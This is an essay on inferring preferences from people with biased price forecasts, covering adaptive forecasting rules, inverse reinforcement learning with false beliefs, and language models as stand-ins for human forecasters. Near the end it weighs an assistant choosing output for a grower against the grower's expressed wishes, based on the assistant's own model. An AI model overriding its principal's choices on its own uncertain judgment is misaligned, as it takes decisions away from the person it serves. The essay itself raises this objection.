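How confidently the observer can choose between rules depends on the noise. If slips typically measure 1 unit, the best adaptive fit makes the three outputs about ten times as probable as the best naive fit does. That comparison is biased toward the adaptive rule, which has an extra parameter to adjust. A fairer method averages the likelihood over all the values of $\phi$ that seemed plausible beforehand. If those values are spread evenly from 0.25 to 1, the odds in favor of the adaptive rule drop to between five and six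 to one. If slips typically measure 2 units, the same method gives odds of only about three to two, which are too weak to be much help in choosing a rule.

Written forecasts help much more. The double who has naive expectations and dislikes change would have produced the same three outputs, so the outputs don't change the odds between the two. But the double expected 60 in the second season. If the grower wrote down 53 before that season, and written forecasts are typically off by 3, that forecast multiplies the odds in favour of the adaptive grower by about 15.

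### When the rule itself can change

If the grower may switch rules, the rule in use becomes something else the observer has to infer each season. Statisticians call this a *hidden Markov model*. The observer keeps a probability $w_{h,t}$ that the grower is using rule $h$, and updates it after every output:

$$w_{h,t}\;\propto\;\mathcal N\!\Big(q_t;\ \frac{p^e_{h,t}}{c},\ \frac{1}{\beta c}\Big)\ \sum_j w_{j,t-1}\,M_{jh}$$

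$M_{jh}$ is the probability of switching from rule $j$ to rule $h$ between seasons. The heuristics switching model calculates it from the rules' recent errors.

The grower who saw prices of 50, 60 and 70 might have begun to extrapolate. The observer knows from earlier seasons that $c$ is 2 and was 90% sure that the grower used the naive rule. A tenth of growers reconsider their rule each season, and the trend rule has just done better, so the observer lowers the probability of the naive rule to 81% before seeing the new output. The naive rule predicts an output of 35 and the trend rule predicts 40. The grower produces 40. With slips of about 2 units, that output is 23 times as probable under the trend rule as under the naive rule, so the observer is now 84% sure that the grower uses the trend rule. The observer's estimate of $c$ barely changes.

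This is easy to compute as long as every rule keeps its own running forecast, as in the switching model. But a real grower who goes back to adaptive forecasting might start from whatever they last believed. The current forecast then depends on every earlier switch, and with two rules and 20 seasons there are about a million possible histories. An observer would have to sample from these histories instead of adding them all up. Rawat and Rust describe a suitable Bayesian approach, which samples the hidden variables along with the unknown parameters.

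### Whether the grower foresees a change of mind

An adaptive grower's forecast will be different next year. Step 3 involves an easily missed modeling choice about whether the grower knows this when planning.

It makes no difference for the ordinary crop, because the grower decides output afresh each season, but it matters when a decision is hard to undo. Suppose the grower's forecast is 50 and they could plant a vine, either this season or next, that will bear one unit a season for ten seasons, starting the season after planting. Each season counts for 95% as much as the one before, so at planting time the ten harvests together are worth about 7.62 times the expected price. Planting takes effort worth 360. A grower who plans as if the current forecast were final values the harvests at 381, gains 21 by planting, and sees no reason to wait.

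Another grower has the same forecast and the same rule, but expects to revise the forecast. The grower thinks the next price is equally likely to be 40 or 60. If it is 60, the forecast will be 56.5 and the vine will look worth about 71 more than it costs. If it is 40, the forecast will be 43.5 and the grower will leave the ground bare. Waiting is therefore worth $0.95\times 0.5\times 71\approx 34$, which is more than the 21 from planting now, so the grower waits.

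An observer who sees bare ground and assumes the first kind of planning concludes that planting would have required an effort of at least 381 from the grower. An observer who assumes the second kind can conclude only that the effort would have been more than about 336.

Economists call the first kind *anticipated utility*, after a model by David Kreps. Cogley and Sargent (2008), in *Anticipated Utility and Rational Expectations as Approximations of Bayesian Decision Making*, compared it with the exact solution for someone who doesn't know the true probabilities, learns them by Bayes' rule and takes future learning into account. In several examples about saving and spending, anticipated utility came closer to the exact solution than assuming that people already know the probabilities. It is therefore a reasonable default, and it is much easier to compute than the exact solution. But Cogley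 and Sargent tested how well it approximates ideal behaviour, so their results don't tell an observer how growers actually plan.

Modeling foresight also requires an assumption about how uncertain the grower feels, such as the "40 or 60" in the example, because the adaptive rule gives only one number, 50. The observer should fit both versions and report $c$ under each if the record contains hard-to-reverse decisions, but can postpone the question if it contains only annual crops.

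### Where the method comes from

Evans and colleagues built the same distinction into an early system for inferring preferences from flawed choices. To model temptation, they assumed *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of a reward at delay $d$ by $1+kd$. Such a person may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30, then change their mind when day 30 arrives. A "Naive" person, such as Alice, doesn't foresee the change of mind, so she sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A "Sophisticated" person, such as Beth, does foresee it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

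The system inferred tastes, beliefs, discounting strength, noise level and planner type together by trying every combination on a grid of values. To test the results, the researchers asked people to explain the same walks. In one experiment with 120 people, the favourite explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In another, 31 people explained one walk and 40 the other in their own words, without being told what the walker knew. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest for the model and for the people, with false beliefs and plain preferences ahead of temptation in both rankings.

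In the last and most striking experiment, the walker ate at the doughnut chain twice and at the café only once, yet the model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of people agreed. That is only 27 of 50 people, a majority that could easily be due to chance. Agreement also can't establish that the model is right, because human judges may share its mistakes and nobody knew the invented walker's true preferences.

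Reddy and colleagues got round that problem by first observing a person in tasks with known goals and inferring how the person thinks their actions affect the world. They then held that belief fixed and inferred the reward in new tasks. One known task is not enough, because if a player is always trying to reach the same spot, a belief that every action leads straight there would explain anything the player does.

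In simulated grid worlds, this two-stage method recovered accurate rewards from people with wrong beliefs, and the standard method did not. A variant of an earlier algorithm that inferred rewards and beliefs simultaneously did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The researchers note that their algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but that the right beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

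They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites as the known tasks. The players behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Software used this to guess where each player was trying to go, then fired the engines that would actually take them there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 2.75 out of 7 without help and 5.25 with it. This is good evidence that the software had captured something real about their beliefs, but the experiment tested assistance, and the researchers tested reward inference only on simulated people.

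For the grower, a paid game of forecasting local crop prices could serve as the known task. The observer could estimate $\phi$ from the game and then use that estimate to infer $c$ from the ledger. People often change rules between settings, so using the estimate as a prior would be safer than holding $\phi$ fixed.

Sometimes there are no known tasks. Ze Gong and Yu Zhang's *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020) infers rewards and beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot's behaviour. The method assumes that people rate the behaviour by how closely it matches how they would want the robot to act, given what they think it can do. It then uses *variational inference*, which searches for the simple probability distributions over rewards and beliefs that come closest to the true posterior.

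In simulations on a 49-square grid, the raters believed either that the robot's up and down controls were reversed or that all four controls were rotated. The table shows how far each method's inferred rewards were from the true ones.

| Method | Up and down reversed | All controls rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's joint inference | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| Variant of an earlier joint method | 16.43 | 17.62 |
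| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Standard method, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 28.02 |

Both methods that assumed the raters' beliefs were correct learned the opposite of what the raters wanted. But the simulated ratings had the kind of random error that the joint method assumes, so the test favored that method.

In their experiment with people, Gong and Zhang recruited 40 participants online and kept 24 after removing careless answers. Half rated a humanoid robot that fetched coffee, and half rated a wheeled one. In the rain, the robot could get wet or hold an umbrella and risk spilling the coffee. People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill (3.58 out of 5, against 2.92 for the wheeled robot), although the researchers had made it less likely to. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). From the ratings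 alone, the joint method inferred both differences in the right direction. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry. The joint method's result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because each group had only 12 people and only the direction of the differences could be checked.

Gong and Zhang suggest part of the reason joint inference worked here when Reddy and colleagues found it so difficult. They argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies when the observer doesn't know how the person plans, and their own method specifies this in advance. They concede that several combinations of reward and belief can still fit the same ratings, and that their assumptions about the form of the answer help to pick one. A forecasting rule is a much stronger assumption because it reduces the adaptive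 grower's beliefs to $\phi$ and a starting forecast, whereas beliefs about the robot on a 49-square grid consist of 196 separate probability distributions, one for each square and action.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) simplifies the problem in a related way. Its demonstrator plans with a simplified version of the task, and the observer tries to infer both the simplification and what the demonstrator wants.

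### Demonstrators who are still learning

All of these methods treat the demonstrator's way of choosing as fixed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026), Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues at Berkeley studied what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film-goer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They proved results for two kinds of learner.

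The *no-regret* learner may do anything, as long as the average loss from not having chosen the best action all along shrinks to zero. An observer can easily find out what such a person likes best by guessing that it is whatever they did last. The total loss from acting on that guess is at most 1 more than the learner's own, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. But the observer can't find out how much the person likes anything else. The proof uses the example of someone who always picks the same film. They may love it and hate the rest, or like all films equally, and they have no regret in either case. Any guess the observer makes will be badly wrong in one of these cases, however long they watch.

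The other learner is noisily rational and acts on estimates of the rewards that converge on the truth. The observer can recover every reward, up to a constant, by counting how often the learner picks each option. If the learner picks one option 73% of the time and the other 27%, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1, so the first is worth about $1/\beta$ more. Early mistakes distort the counts, but the total error grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error shrinks to zero.

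| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Noisily rational learner with converging estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The probability of each choice once learning is over | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The size of every reward | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The "conjectured" entries don't follow from the proved bound, even though anyone who knows all the rewards also knows the best action. The proved bound gets worse when the person rarely chooses some of the options, whereas the conjectured bounds don't.

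A person who keeps a biased forecasting rule fits neither description. In the market where prices scatter around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a naive grower's forecasts are as wrong in the fiftieth season as in the first, so the estimates never converge. If the grower's $c$ is 2, they lose an average of 25 a season compared with always producing 50 units. That is only 1% of what the crop is worth to them, but it never shrinks, so the grower isn't a no-regret learner either.

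Counting can then give a badly wrong answer. Suppose this grower also has a spare field that is worth planting only at an expected price above 105. With correct expectations, the grower would almost never plant it, because planting loses 5 on average. The naive grower plants it whenever the last price was above 105, about 31% of the time. An observer who counts choices and takes $\beta$ to be 1 concludes that planting is worth only 0.8 less than leaving the field empty, and a longer ledger would make the observer more certain of this wrong number. An observer who models the naive rule would notice that planting follows high prices and could find the threshold of 105 quite quickly.

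Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their noisily rational learner doesn't capture human limitations, because it must eventually estimate the rewards perfectly. They leave more realistic learners to future work.

### A combination nobody seems to have published

As of December 2026, no published system appears to fit the forecasting rules from laboratory markets as part of a method for learning rewards. Researchers have worked on the two problems separately. Pei compared forecasting rules on thousands of laboratory forecasts, but didn't need to infer what the participants wanted, because the experimenters paid them for accuracy. Rawat and Rust mention work by William Hoiles and colleagues that infers rewards from YouTube comments while allowing for the effort that attention takes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (November 2026)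 assumes that people look different numbers of steps ahead in different situations, and infers a single reward from the mixture. It doesn't include a rule for turning past prices into expected ones.

The closest earlier work may also be the oldest. In 1958, Nerlove used the same harvest records to estimate both how quickly farmers revised their price forecasts and how strongly they responded to them. He had only one forecasting rule and no written forecasts, and he could not tell whether farmers were slow to revise their forecasts or slow to change their planting. The procedure here adds a choice of rules, the ability to use written forecasts and a model of noise, but so far it has recovered the preferences only of invented growers who follow one of the rules on the list.

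## Using a learned model or a language model in place of a written rule

A real grower may follow none of the rules on the list. An observer could instead train a flexible model, such as a neural network, on records of behaviour to learn how people forecast and plan. Or the observer could ask a language model, which has learned from a large amount of human writing, to forecast as a person would.

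A formula such as the adaptive rule may take only a few ledger entries to fit. But if the grower forecasts in some other way, more data won't make the formula correct. A flexible model can represent almost any way of forecasting, which makes it easier to mistake an odd preference for an odd forecast, or the reverse.

### Learning how someone plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried the flexible approach on simulated people. They trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's whole planning procedure. The network took a map and a reward function and gave the probability of each move. They first kept the rewards fixed and adjusted the network until its moves matched the demonstrator's. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted a guess at the reward on a new map until the network reproduced the demonstrator's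 moves there.

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result means that a learned model can't replace a written rule without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the observer knows the rewards in some tasks or the person is close to rational. When they assumed near-rationality, they first trained a neural network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

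The 12 demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids. One was rational, five had different biases, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The overconfident demonstrator overestimated the chance that a move would go as intended, and the underconfident one underestimated it, so both had false beliefs about what would happen next. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward.

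| Demonstrator | Learned planner, some rewards known | Learned planner, near-rationality assumed | Network trained on noisy rationality | Exact planner, rationality assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 89.5% | 86.4% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| Rational | 86.9% | 88.5% | 73.9% | 98.1% |
| Overconfident | 82.1% | 86.7% | 70.7% | 97.5% |
| Underconfident | 86.7% | 88.5% | 74.7% | 98.9% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 79.2% | 86.3% | 84.1% | 8.7% |

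Learning the planner scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average than assuming noisy rationality. Shah and colleagues still concluded that the loss from using a network is much larger than this gain, because a network only approximates good planning. For the rational demonstrator, an exact calculation scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored less than 89%.

That verdict seems a little harsh. The exact planner won for all six demonstrators without noise, but it sometimes failed disastrously when their moves were noisy, as real people's are. Shah and colleagues didn't report results for an exact planner that allows for noise, which would have been the fairest comparison. Their score also favors the assumption of rationality. An overconfident walker who reaches the best square reveals its location, which is nearly all a planner needs to know but isn't enough for an observer who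 wants to infer the size of $c$.

Predictive accuracy can be a poor way to choose a model for inferring rewards. After Shah and colleagues rearranged the walls, their jointly trained network predicted 63.6% of the rational demonstrator's moves if they had first trained it on a perfect planner, and 72.4% if they hadn't. But acting on the rewards inferred by the more accurate network earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward.

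These methods also used 8,000 demonstrations, each covering a whole grid, whereas a grower with one crop a year supplies a few dozen numbers in a lifetime. Later researchers have had plenty of human data, but for simpler tasks. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 dataset covering more than 13,000 choices between gambles. Simple machine learning models predicted people's decisions in it, and in 2023 Binz and Schulz did about as well by training a language model on the same data. But people were told the odds, so they had nothing to forecast, and predicting their choices doesn't require separating their beliefs from their preferences.

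Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between flexible models and models built on known human biases. For the grower, this could mean keeping the formula $q=p^e/c$ and replacing only the forecasting rule with a flexible function trained on laboratory forecasts, such as those Pei analysed. The observer would then need the ledger only to determine $c$, and perhaps one number for how strongly this grower reacts to news. The observer would still have to assume that growers forecast like laboratory participants.

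### Language models in a laboratory market

A language model is already trained, so an observer with no forecasting data could use one immediately. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, 2025) tested whether language models' forecasts resemble people's. In March and April 2024, they reran the markets of Heemeijer and colleagues with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) and GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview).

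In each market, six copies of a model forecast the price for 50 periods, and their average forecast determined the price. Feedback was positive in some markets and negative in others. The instructions were close to the original ones but also asked each copy to explain its reasoning before giving a number. Every copy received all past prices. The researchers varied the *memory*, meaning how many of its own earlier answers each copy received, and the *temperature*, which controls how random the output is.

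Memory mattered more than temperature. With a memory of one answer, GPT-4's markets didn't settle under either kind of feedback. With a memory of three or five, the price under negative feedback settled within 15 periods, even at a low temperature. Human groups usually took ten periods or fewer, while GPT-3.5 took about 25 with a memory of three and a temperature of 1. With the same settings under positive feedback, GPT-4's price soon settled slightly above equilibrium, while GPT-3.5's made large, slow swings. Each pattern had also appeared in some human groups.

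The models' forecasting rules were also similar to people's in the most important respect, the trend coefficient $g$. With positive feedback, it averaged 0.67 for people, and was similar for GPT-4 and higher for GPT-3.5. With negative feedback, it was close to zero for people and both models. The match is impressive, but the original experiment had been in print for 15 years, so the models may have learned from descriptions of it.

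The copies were much more alike than the people were. With positive feedback, one group of people started from the last price and added a trend, while another also gave weight to their old forecasts. The models produced no separate group that started from the last price.

The rule the copies followed with negative feedback is less clear. In their results, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe all the copies as naive, but in their discussion they call the copies less naive than people. GPT-4's copies can't have been strictly naive from the start, because their price settled within 15 periods, and six naive forecasters who began 20 away from the equilibrium would still have been almost 10 away by then.

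A language model's written explanation can contradict its forecast. At the peak of one price bubble formed by copies of GPT-3.5, one copy stopped the rise by lowering its forecast by 2.5, just after writing that it expected the price to go up further. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower number to randomness in the model's output. An observer who relied on the explanation would have inferred the wrong forecast.

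### Forecasting series that nobody can influence

The results are less human-like when the series doesn't depend on the forecasts. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) repeated Afrouzi and colleagues' experiments with six models from 2023 and 2024. They showed each model a chart of 40 past values and asked for forecasts over five rounds, using 100 simulated series for each level of persistence.

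For one round ahead, the forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a persistence close to the true one. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as smaller models, overreacted much as people do, most strongly when persistence was low. The three larger models also overreacted when forecasting five rounds ahead. An observer who used GPT-4 as a stand-in for a grower would therefore get nearly rational forecasts for next season's crop but biased ones for an orchard that takes years to bear fruit.

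Asking a model to behave more like a person may not work. Bini and colleagues told 12 models to think of themselves as real-world retail investors, and found that this didn't significantly change how rational their answers to questions about beliefs were. Giving the larger models the formula for the series they were forecasting made their short-term forecasts more biased, whereas the same information hadn't changed people's forecasts. So a model can show a human bias and still respond differently from people to new information.

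Training has stronger effects than instructions. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the same kind of task to Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download and change, and measured how its forecast errors varied with its forecast revisions. In the table, a coefficient of $-0.456$ means that when the model raised its forecast by 10, the outcome typically fell 4.56 further short of the forecast.

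| Version of Qwen3-32B | Independent values | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $-0.456$ | $-0.260$ |
| Told to be a sophisticated rational investor | $-0.472$ | $-0.255$ |
| Warned about extrapolation | $-0.438$ | $-0.150$ |
| Trained on rational forecasts | $-0.073$ | $-0.027$ |

The training used about 30,000 examples and cost a few hundred dollars. Afterwards, the coefficients were no longer distinguishable from zero at any level of persistence. However, the coefficients are better for detecting overreaction than for measuring its size. For example, when the values are independent, the rational forecast is always zero. A forecaster who halved every forecast would halve both the predictable part of each error and every revision, leaving the coefficient unchanged.

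An observer would want to train a model in the opposite direction, towards human forecasts instead of rational ones. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) warn that training a model to imitate people typically takes tens of thousands of data points, which few experiments provide. They compared 11 untrained models with people in nine experiments on business decisions, including one in which people forecast demand from its past values. The table gives the adaptive weight $\phi$ for people and for the four models whose weights they discuss.

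| Forecaster | $\phi$ when shocks soon pass | $\phi$ when shocks mostly last |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.358 | 0.709 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.403 | 0.515 |
| GPT-4 | 0.164 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.152 | 0.261 |

All 11 models reproduced the direction of both human errors, overreacting to shocks that soon passed and underreacting to those that lasted. That may be enough to test a theory about the direction of a bias, but inferring a preference also requires knowing the bias's size.

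Suppose the price rises permanently from 40 to 60, and a grower with a $c$ of 2 and people's $\phi$ of 0.89 has seen one season at the new price. The grower forecasts 57.8 and produces 28.9. An observer who used GPT-4's $\phi$ of 0.331 would assume a forecast of 46.6 and infer a $c$ of 1.61, which is 19% too low. An observer who assumed correct expectations would infer 2.08, which is 4% too high. In this case, using a simulator with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength leads to a larger error in $c$ than assuming no bias.

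### Asking what another person would do

In those experiments the models made the forecasts themselves. An observer could instead ask a language model to predict what a person will choose, or to explain what a choice reveals about them. Liu and colleagues tested both uses with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B.

The researchers tested predictions on 9,831 problems from the gambling data. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the option with the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's real choices at 0.61, and the best of the five models reached 0.64. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers became less rational and closer to people's real choices.

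To test how language models explain people's choices, Liu and colleagues used 47 cases in which somebody chooses one of several sets of objects and an onlooker has to infer which objects that person likes. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human onlookers. This agreement doesn't show that the inferences are correct, because psychologists have found that people also assume others are more rational than they really are. A language model and a panel of people might therefore both conclude that a grower dislikes effort when the grower has only forecast badly.

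Newer models still tend to choose rationally for themselves. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, published in October 2026, reports that GPT-5.2 took a gamble instead of a sure amount 99.2% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 2.6% of the time when it had the lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 83.5% and 10.8% of the time, and the older GPT-4o mini 82.9% and 53.6%. These figures don't show what the models would predict about people, and describing people may be easier for a model than imitating them.

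*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons of language models with people in strategic games, published since 2022, and finds that the models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people are.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have rerun the forecasting markets, or the experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues, with a model from the second half of 2026 and published the results. The existing results may therefore overstate or understate how well current models stand in for people. If larger models keep getting better at short-term forecasting, they will become worse stand-ins unless somebody trains them to reproduce human errors. But they might also get better at describing those errors when asked.

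### One grower is not the average participant

Even a simulator that matched people's average forecast exactly could lead an observer to infer the wrong preferences for everyone. Suppose two growers both have a $c$ of 2, and the price has just risen from 40 to 60. One forecasts 60 and produces 30, and the other forecasts 46 and produces 23. The simulator gives their average forecast, 53. The observer then infers a $c$ of 1.77 for the first grower and 2.30 for the second, and concludes that they differ in how much they mind effort, when they differ only in how they forecast.

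A higher temperature makes the simulated forecasts more varied by adding fresh randomness to every answer, but the observer needs differences that persist, such as a cautious forecaster staying cautious season after season. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that changing a model's settings could partly recover the spread of human choices but not the strategic process behind it. In a game where players contribute to a shared fund, people's contributions fell over the rounds, while the models' stayed flat or rose. In Zhang and colleagues' forecasting task, the wrong spread in Llama 3.3 70B's answers accounted for more than 70% of the gap between its answers and people's.

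Language models may also act on their forecasts more fully than people do. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, had 14 models forecast and trade an asset with a constant fundamental value of 14. The models extrapolated recent returns, as many people do, but their trades followed their stated forecasts much more closely than those of the Vanguard investors studied by Giglio and colleagues. Ouyang and Sui suggest this is partly because the model generates its trade from text that includes its forecast. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the investors, who faced taxes and other demands on their attention. Still, estimating $\tau$, the weight people put on their own forecasts, from simulated growers would probably give a value that is too high.

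The results can also change greatly when a company updates its model. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, the price was typically about 10.7 away from the fundamental value when Llama 3.1 70B did all the trading, but only about 0.2 away with Llama 3.3 70B. An observer who switched versions halfway through a study might wrongly infer that every grower's preferences had changed.

A language model's main advantage over a formula is that it can use written information. If the grower's diary mentions a frost in the next region or a rumour about a new buyer, the adaptive rule can't use that information, but a language model can estimate how far it might move the grower's forecast. The observer could add a fixed version of the model to the list of candidate rules and compare its estimates with what the grower wrote down before each season. Without written forecasts to compare, the adaptive rule is the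 safer choice, because the observer can vary $\phi$ and see how much the estimate of $c$ depends on it.

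## Testing the fitted model and acting on it

A fitted model nearly always matches the ledger well, because the observer chose the rule and the value of $c$ to make it match. Before anyone acts on the estimate, the observer should use it to make predictions that would probably fail if the rule or the preference were wrong.

### Predictions that can fail

A grower's dislike of effort shouldn't depend on which way the price last moved, so the observer can test the fitted rule by calculating $c$ separately for periods when the price was rising, falling and flat. Suppose the grower is really naive, with a $c$ of 2, but the observer has settled on the adaptive rule with $\phi=0.65$. In the second season after a rise from 40 to 60, the grower produces 30, and the observer assumes a forecast of 53 and infers a $c$ of 1.77. In the second season after a fall from 60 to 40, the grower produces 20,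 and the observer assumes a forecast of 47 and infers a $c$ of 2.35. At a steady price, the inferred $c$ is 2.

A $c$ that is too low after rises and too high after falls means the assumed rule reacts too slowly. The opposite pattern means it reacts too fast. If $c$ drifts over the years regardless of the price, the grower may have become older or richer. The gap between 1.77 and 2.35 is far too large to be chance if slips are about 1 unit, but it could easily be chance if they are 4 units.

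This test can't distinguish a grower who forecasts adaptively from one who behaves the same way because they dislike change, since an observer who mistakes one for the other still finds a perfectly stable $c$.

Moving to a market with different persistence is a harder test. Suppose a grower uses the mean-reverting rule with $k=0.55$ in a market where prices average 100 and are independent from season to season. The grower then moves to a market with the same average, but where 80% of each deviation carries over to the next season. If the grower adapts as people did in the experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues, $k$ should rise to about 0.91. After a price of 120, output would then be 59.1, whereas a model with $k$ fixed at 0.55 predicts 55.5. When the fixed-$k$ prediction fails, the observer should refit $k$ but keep the old $c$. If that works, the grower's rule depends on the market and the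 estimated preference still holds. If no plausible $k$ works, the old $c$ was probably wrong, or the new crop takes a different amount of effort.

Assenza, Heemeijer and colleagues (2021), in *Managing self-organization of expectations through monetary policy*, tested the heuristics switching model in this way. They took its four rules and three settings from the asset markets and used them to predict inflation in laboratory economies, where people forecast inflation and output. The economies differed in how strongly the central bank raised interest rates when inflation rose. The table gives the mean squared error of the inflation predictions one period ahead.

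| Model | Rate rises 1 point per point of inflation | 1.005 points | 1.015 points | 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 3.41 | 5.85 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Adaptive | 61.70 | 47.99 | 4.35 | 0.37 |
| Weak trend-following | 19.17 | 12.15 | 1.59 | 0.09 |
| Strong trend-following | 1.16 | 3.60 | 2.05 | 0.21 |
| Anchor-and-adjustment | 58.79 | 30.22 | 2.36 | 0.20 |

The switching model did well, considering that it was borrowed from another kind of market. Strong trend-following beat it only under the two weakest policies, where inflation often exploded and people seem to have moved to that rule faster than the model allows. An observer who had picked strong trend-following based on the first column would have had three times the switching model's error in the last column. But the test wasn't completely blind, because the researchers had also checked that the four rules resembled the forecasts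 in their own data.

The observer can also repeat the announcement test with a promised price of 60, and ask for a written forecast to make any failure easier to interpret. If the written forecast doesn't change, the grower didn't believe the news, and the result is no evidence about $c$. If the forecast changes to 60 but output rises only gradually to 30, the grower dislikes change or is slow to act. If output goes immediately to 25 and stays there, the preference estimate is wrong, and $c$ is 2.4.

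The observer can also test the model by leaving some written forecasts out of the fit and then predicting them. It is best if these cover a whole run of seasons that includes a price change, because almost any rule can fill a single gap when prices are steady. If the prediction errors vary with the last price change, the rule is wrong even if it fits the outputs, and its error has probably distorted the estimate of $c$. Errors that are always in the same direction suggest that the grower has information the rule leaves out, or writes down cautious numbers. Even perfect predictions are no evidence about $c$, since the grower's dislike of effort doesn't affect the written forecasts. The observer can test that half of the model using output under a guaranteed price.

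### Three ways to help

Suppose the model has passed its tests, and the grower is the trend-follower with $g=1.3$ and $c=2$. The price has just risen from 40 to 60 and will stay there, but the grower expects 86 and plans to produce 43. An assistant with a reliable forecast of 60 could copy that choice, make a better one on the grower's behalf, or give the grower the forecast and let them decide.

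| What the assistant does | Output | Payoff at a price of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the grower's choice | 43 | 731 |
| Chooses for the grower, using the better forecast | 30 | 900 |
| Offers the forecast, and the grower ignores it | 43 | 731 |
| Offers the forecast, and the grower moves halfway towards it | 36.5 | 858 |
| Offers the forecast, and the grower believes it | 30 | 900 |

The payoffs come from $60q-q^2$. In general, an output of $q$ falls short of the best possible payoff by

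$$\text{loss}=\frac{c}{2}\Big(q-\frac{p}{c}\Big)^2$$

The loss depends on the square of the error, so a grower who moves only halfway towards the better forecast still recovers three-quarters of the 169 that moving all the way would recover.

Copying looks modest, but it preserves every forecasting mistake. So does assuming correct expectations, which also leads the assistant to recommend 43.

Choosing for the grower gives the best result when the assistant is right about the price. But to a grower who still expects a price of 86, an output of 30 seems worth 1,680 and an output of 43 seems worth 1,849. The assistant and the grower agree about what the grower wants and disagree only about the price, yet the grower expects to lose 169 from the intervention, exactly as much as the assistant expects the grower to gain.

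The assistant can be wrong about the price or about $c$. If $c$ is 2, producing 30 is better than producing 43 only if the price turns out to be below 73. If the price is 60, producing 30 is better only if $c$ is above 1.64.

### Manifest and true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi's *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* gives the usual justification for looking past what people choose. A person's *manifest preferences* are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their *true preferences* are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. The grower's manifest preference is to produce 43, and their true preference is to produce 30.

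Harsanyi thought that morality should aim to satisfy true preferences. He also accepted a principle of preference autonomy, which makes a person's own wants the final test of what is good for them. An assistant that follows him may correct the grower's arithmetic or price forecast, but may not replace the grower's aims with supposedly better ones.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. Medicine A would work and B would not, so Ron's informed preference is for A. This seems hard to dispute, but Ron's case is unusually easy because doctors can check which drug works and nobody doubts that he wants to recover. The grower's assistant, by contrast, has only a forecast of the price and an estimate of $c$.

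The main objection to acting on true preferences rests on that difference. The objection is that an assistant can override people because of a doubtful model, by calling any choice that disagrees with the model a mistake. Harsanyi's concessions give this objection some force. He describes informed preferences as theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly, and he admits that we often lack reliable information even about manifest preferences, and that this problem is worse for true ones.

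Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, distinguishes two uses of an appeal to true preferences: correcting people's preferences about means and correcting their ultimate preferences. Jones wants to go to Chicago only to see his friend Brown, but Brown has moved to Los Angeles. Setting aside Jones's preference for the trip leaves what he ultimately wants unchanged. Correcting an ultimate preference, such as a desire for artistic achievement that began with a childhood misunderstanding, needs a further argument. Regan asks what good it does people to satisfy preferences they would have under ideal conditions but don't actually have. Those preferences might even be harder to satisfy, and leave the person more frustrated.

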